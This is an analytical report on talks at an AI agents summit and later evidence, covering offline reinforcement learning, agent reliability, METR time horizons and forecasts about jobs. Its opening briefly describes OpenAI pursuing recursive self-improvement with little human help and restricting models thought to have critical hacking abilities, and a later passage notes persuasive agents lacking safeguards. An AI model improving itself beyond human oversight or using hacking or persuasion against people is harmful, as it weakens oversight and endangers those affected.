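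Yet OpenAI is still working towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human help. Fortune (2026) reports that many safety experts fear this process, though some people hope it will bring a breakthrough in safety. Pachocki says OpenAI is continuing because this is the only way to stay at the frontier, and because defending against dangerous AI will take powerful, aligned AI. Every competitor can give the same reasons, which is a good argument for rules that bind all of them.

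Such rules would also have to cover more than one model at a time. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted where its Astra models could run because they might have had critical hacking abilities. The following week, OpenAI gave Astra-class models 59% less computing power in the training work it analysed, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

### Levine on learning from mediocre conversations

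Levine spoke about how agents can learn good strategies from mediocre examples. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, usually through trial and error. A customer-service agent can't practise by having many bad conversations with real customers, and simulated customers may not behave like real ones. Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded data, such as old conversations and how they ended. According to Sandbox Labs AI, Levine said that agents trained this way on suboptimal data "could outperform the humans that generated the data".

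A small example shows how this apparent paradox can arise. Suppose a helpline gives each call 20 points if it solves the problem and deducts one point per minute. Anna finds the fault in two minutes by asking one good question, but then spends three minutes reading out general tips that don't help. Ben takes twelve minutes to find the same fault with a long questionnaire, then explains the right repair in three.

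| Opening | Ending | Score | Recorded? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short question | General tips | −2 − 3 = −5 | Yes (Anna) |
| Questionnaire | Right repair | 20 − 12 − 3 = 5 | Yes (Ben) |
| Short question | Right repair | 20 − 2 − 3 = 15 | No |
| Questionnaire | General tips | −12 − 3 = −15 | No |

The learner works backwards from the end of the call. Once the adviser knows the fault, explaining the repair scores 17 points (20 − 3) and giving the tips scores −3, so the learner values knowing the fault at 17. Asking the short question first subtracts 2, for a total of 15, while the questionnaire subtracts 12, for a total of 5. The learner therefore combines Anna's opening with Ben's ending and scores 15, although neither adviser ever scored more than 5. A system that imitated both advisers equally would average 0.

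This works only if the two calls pass through the same situation. The callers who sat through Ben's questionnaire may have been unusually patient people who would follow any instructions. If so, the combination will do worse with ordinary callers than in the table, and nothing in the recordings would reveal the problem.

The method also fails if nobody in the recordings explains the right repair. The best the learner can do is copy Anna's call, which scores −5. It might do worse by overrating an option nobody has tried, since there is no record of how that turns out. Cautious versions of the method therefore deduct points from options that are rare in the data, which makes them safer but less likely to try anything new.

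Levine and his co-authors expressed this limit mathematically in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022). They divided how often the best strategy takes a step by how often that step occurs in the data, and used the largest such ratio. If the best strategy always includes explaining the repair, and half the recorded calls include it, the ratio for that step is 2. If only one call in a hundred includes it, the ratio is 100, and their guarantee requires about fifty times as many calls for the same accuracy. If no call includes it, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. They also found that when the recordings come from an expert, and nothing further is known about the task, offline reinforcement learning has no advantage over imitation. Its advantage is clearest with noisy data and long tasks.

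So recombining recorded steps can outperform the people who made the recordings, but it can't supply the kind of new idea Pachocki found missing at AtCoder. Levine seems to have addressed this by letting the language model propose steps. Verbus reports that he wanted to combine offline learning with the model's "latent world model", the sense of how events tend to unfold that it picked up in training.

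Hong, Dragan and Levine had described such a combination that May in *Planning without Search* (2025). They train a small network on recorded dialogues to estimate how likely a strategy is to lead to a particular outcome. The language model proposes a strategy and generates two good and two bad possible outcomes, the network estimates the probability of each, and the model can then revise its plan. In one test, an agent asking a sceptical donor to give to charity planned to talk about the charity's achievements. The network estimated a 58% chance that the donor would stay unconvinced, so the agent instead offered evidence of how the charity accounts for its money.

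The average donation in the training dialogues was $0.21 out of a possible $2. It rose to $0.87 with the new method. But GPT-4 already got $0.54 with ordinary step-by-step prompting, so half of the gain may come from GPT-4 being a better model than GPT-3.5, which produced the dialogues. The evidence from Avalon, a game of hidden identities, is stronger. GPT-4 with ordinary prompting won 21% of games, about the same as the players in the training data, while the win rate with the new method was 47%.

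Neither test shows an agent outperforming humans, because language models played the donors and produced the training dialogues. Hong and colleagues needed a separate network for each task. They warn that persuasive agents could do harm and that their method has no safeguard against it.

There are two obvious ways to get steps that the recordings lack. One is to have a language model invent conversations and learn from those, as in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (2023), though this is limited to conversations the model can generate. The other is to let the system act and record what happens. In a 2026 talk, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, Levine proposed this for robots, which would start with human demonstrations and then keep learning from their own experience. This is probably easier for robots than for a helpline, because a robot can drop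 a cup many times in a laboratory without affecting customers.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Matei Zaharia, describes a method for having a model rewrite its own instructions, which also learns from past attempts. The method keeps a rewritten prompt if it does better on a small batch of tasks, and to avoid getting stuck, it builds on any prompt that is the best on at least one task. With the small model Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 54.9 across six benchmarks, compared with 48.9 for reinforcement learning and 45.2 for the original prompts. It used about 3,900 attempts per benchmark on average, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. Its biggest lead over reinforcement learning, 62.3 to 43.3, was on questions that require facts from several documents, where a prompt can tell the model to search for whatever the first search missed. It scored lower than reinforcement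 learning, 32 to 38, on AIME-2025, a set of competition mathematics problems.

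## Reliability and jobs: the speakers' claims and the press report

Three days after the summit, Goldman (2025), in the Fortune newsletter piece *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree*, described the day's overall message as cautious. According to the headline, researchers agreed that agents had "a long way to go". Sherwin Wu, who ran engineering for the OpenAI service that developers build on, said, "I still don't think agents have really lived up to their promise," and added that they had not made day-to-day work feel very different. Ed Chi of Google DeepMind stressed the gap between what agents do in curated demonstrations and what real use requires. Several speakers pointed to "narrow wins" in fields such as coding.

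Wu's remark is somewhat credible because it reflected poorly on products OpenAI was selling. But the headline overstates the article's evidence. Goldman reports cautious views from three of the 24 mainstage speakers (Wu, Chi and Jakub Pachocki), none of whom worked for Nvidia. Goldman cites the Nvidia researcher in the article, Bill Dally, only as an optimist, for suggesting that better hardware would make agents more powerful.

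Jakub Pachocki was also more hopeful than the article suggests. Goldman reports only his concerns about safety, security and trustworthiness. The transcript of Pachocki's talk includes a passage on safety, but he also expected the models' raw intellectual ability to keep improving, "maybe more rapidly than before". The two views are compatible, since a model can get smarter quickly while products built on it still fail too often to be trusted.

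Wu's complaint was soon out of date, at least inside OpenAI, where by August 2026 research staff were using about three agent-workdays for every human workday. The pattern of "narrow wins" lasted longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of the actions agents took through its public API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

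Goldman's article seems to be the only press report by a journalist who attended the summit, which it covers in a few hundred words. Some news stories from the same week that look like coverage of Vinod Khosla's appearance there are based on a podcast.

### Small errors over many steps

Ion Stoica, the Berkeley professor who co-founded Databricks and Anyscale, gave a keynote on reliability. According to *From Demos to Deployment*, Stoica saw it as the main obstacle to putting agents into production, and wanted every prototype to be followed by explicit specifications, continuous tests and rich observability. For an agent that handles refunds, the specification might allow a refund only within 30 days and only to the original card. The tests would run the agent through a few hundred old requests each time someone changed its model or instructions. Observability means recording every action,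 so that if a refund goes to the wrong card, an engineer can find the faulty step.

Reliability matters more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete about 36% (0.95^20) of tasks that require 20 correct steps. To complete 90% of them, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

Checking each step helps a great deal. Suppose a test after each step catches four in five errors, and the agent then retries the failed step once with the same 95% chance of success. Each step now has a 1.2% chance of going wrong: 1% because the test misses the error, and 0.2% because the retry also fails. The agent completes about 79% of the tasks instead of 36%. With a single check at the end and one retry of the whole task, it would complete only 59%, even if the check were perfect.

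These figures assume that the test never rejects good work and that the agent can undo a bad step. An agent can rewrite a draft, but it may not be able to recall a payment. Real errors aren't independent either. An agent that misreads a date in step two may then get every later step wrong, and a checker built on the same model may misread the date too.

Karthik Narasimhan, of Princeton and the customer-service company Sierra, argued that agents should monitor themselves and cross-check their work, and that predictability and alignment matter more than raw capability. For example, a shop might have two agents that each handle 80% of refund requests correctly. If one fails on every foreign-currency request and the other fails at random, the first is much easier to use because the shop can send foreign-currency requests to a person.

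*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, gives an idea of how predictable agents were that summer. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many of its failures were therefore consistent, but a user would have had to run the same task several times to find that out.

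### What agent builders reported

A survey of people who build agents supports Stoica's emphasis on reliability, although it isn't independent of the summit. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between late July and late October 2025. They distributed the survey through the summit, Berkeley RDI's online course, a meetup and professional networks. Their *Events & Workshops* page also describes an invitation to take part at a San Francisco meetup three days after the summit. Some respondents may therefore have just heard Stoica call reliability the main obstacle. Stoica, Dawn Song and Matei Zaharia are also co-authors, and Anyscale helped fund the work.

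The main results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in production or pilot use. Asked for their top challenge, 38% chose "core technical performance", compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Pan and colleagues treat this as a finding about reliability, but the category also includes robustness and scalability.

Builders mostly dealt with unreliability by limiting what agents did on their own. About 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each step would complete ten steps without an error about 60% of the time, and five steps about 77% of the time. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also set the order of the work in advance. One team's agent, which prepares requests for insurance approval, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews the medical need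 and identifies risks, in that order. Another team's agent investigates faults in live systems but can only write reports for engineers, who make any changes themselves.

Stoica's continuous tests were less common. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. In the survey, 74% used people to check the agent's output, although only 31 respondents answered that question. Only 9% used software that optimises prompts automatically, the approach Zaharia promoted at the summit.

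One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones because upgrades can break an agent tuned to a particular model's behavior. This fits Narasimhan's point that a more capable model doesn't necessarily make a more dependable agent. Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, so their results better describe how people built agents around the time of the summit than how they build them now.

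### How long agents can work

Michele Catasta of Replit, which sells a coding agent, said that coding agents had gone from seconds to about 30 minutes of autonomous work, and that the figure was doubling every seven months. If that trend continued, the figure would reach 30 × 2^(16/7) minutes, or nearly two and a half hours, in December 2026, sixteen months after the summit. Testing this requires knowing whether Catasta meant how long the agent runs or how long the work would take a person, which is unclear from Verbus's notes.

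Anthropic measured running time directly by timing how long each turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasted before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then got somewhat shorter. Catasta's trend predicts about 49 minutes for January, which is close to the length of these rare turns but far above the median. Anthropic's figures stop in early 2026, too early to test the December prediction. Running time is also an awkward measure of progress, because a better agent may finish the same job sooner.

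METR instead measures how long human experts take on each task, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. A two-hour "time horizon" therefore refers to how long the task takes an expert, not how long the agent runs. An agent is typically several times faster than the expert on tasks it completes.

Catasta's growth rate probably came from METR's work. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days, or six and a half months, for its whole series, and about 131 days for models released since 2023. The 30-minute figure fits METR's results less well. GPT-5, released just after the summit, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. At 80% success, its horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted at the time in *tdko's Shortform*. Catasta may have meant the 80% measure, or combined Replit's running times with METR's growth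 rate.

If Catasta did mean human time, a doubling every seven months underestimated how fast the horizon would grow. At that rate, GPT-5's 50% horizon would have reached about ten and a half hours by late November 2026. That month METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A forty-hour week is nearly four times ten and a half hours, though the change of tasks makes the comparison with GPT-5 rough.

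The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if those times were off by as much as individual experts differ, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs originally scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours in METR's earlier set.

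METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and can usually be scored automatically, and the people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam extrapolated the estimates from the models' general capability scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

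METR found a similar weakness in work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Coding was a "narrow win" in 2025 partly because running a program shows whether it works, while judgment is still much harder to check.

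### Headcount and jobs

May Habib, who runs Writer, which sells agents to businesses, described a team that operated with about 10% of its earlier headcount, with people supervising the agents that did the work. If the team produced as much as before, each person was about ten times as productive. Verbus's notes present this as a sign of what future companies will look like, in which agents may even hire people.

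Habib's example is a single case from a vendor, and the notes don't name the company or say how she measured output, quality or cost. The work was also in a new area, where a team can organize around agents from the start but normally has no earlier headcount for comparison. The baseline may therefore have been an estimate of how many people such a project used to need. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also reported a tenfold gain, but in speed. Their agents usually helped experts rather than replacing them, and doing one task ten times faster doesn't necessarily eliminate anyone's job.

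Khosla made the boldest claim about jobs, but the two accounts disagree. According to Verbus's notes, AI is approaching "80% of tasks in 80% of jobs". Khosla's firm, in a one-sentence summary of the chat at Berkeley RDI's event, writes that AI "already performs 80% of valuable jobs". Neither account quotes Khosla directly, so what he said can be confirmed only from the recording.

Khosla's other statements make Verbus's version more likely. Royle (2024), in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*, reported the forecast almost a year before the summit, and Fortune (2025) quoted it a month before. Singju Post (2025) published a transcript of a podcast dated 2 August, the day of the summit, in which Khosla spoke with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. Fortune's *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%* (2026) contains a later version.

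| Date | Source | What AI can do | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Royle | 80% of the work in 80% of jobs | – |
| July 2025 | Fortune | 80% of any economically valuable job | Within five years |
| August 2025, summit | Verbus | 80% of tasks in 80% of jobs | Approaching |
| August 2025, summit | Khosla's firm | 80% of valuable jobs | Already |
| August 2025, podcast | Singju Post | Most of the work in 80% of jobs | Within three to five years |
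| March 2026 | Fortune | 80% of all jobs | By 2030 |

Only his firm's summary describes the change as having already happened, probably by misstating a forecast. If all jobs were the same size, 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs would be 64% of all tasks, and people would still do a fifth of the work in each of those jobs.

Business Today's *AI could replace 80% of jobs in 5 years* (2025) appeared two days after the summit and is easy to mistake for coverage of it, but it cites Kamath's podcast as its source. The headline also changes Khosla's forecast of what AI will be able to do into a claim about what it could replace. Khosla expected guilds and politics to affect how fast people adopt AI, so his forecast was not a forecast of unemployment.

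Khosla is an investor in OpenAI and gains if people believe the forecast. Adarsh Hiremath, whose company Mercor supplies human experts to AI developers, told the audience that expert feedback and evaluation, rather than more chips, would drive the next advances. The cautious speakers also had interests, as Stoica's companies sell infrastructure for building AI systems and people worried about reliability are likely customers.

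The Remote Labor Index tests the claims about work more directly. It gives agents freelance projects that clients paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), less than three months after the summit, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

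This very fast rise makes Khosla's forecast look much less far-fetched than it did in 2025. But the best model still fell short on nearly six in ten projects, and freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs because the client has already described what they want. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

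Forecasters who considered a broader milestone gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, answered 2047. They answered in April and May 2026, before the Fable 5.2 result. The milestone is also far stricter than Khosla's, because a single occupation where people still do better would delay it, so both medians could be right even if AI can do most of the work in 80% of jobs by 2030.
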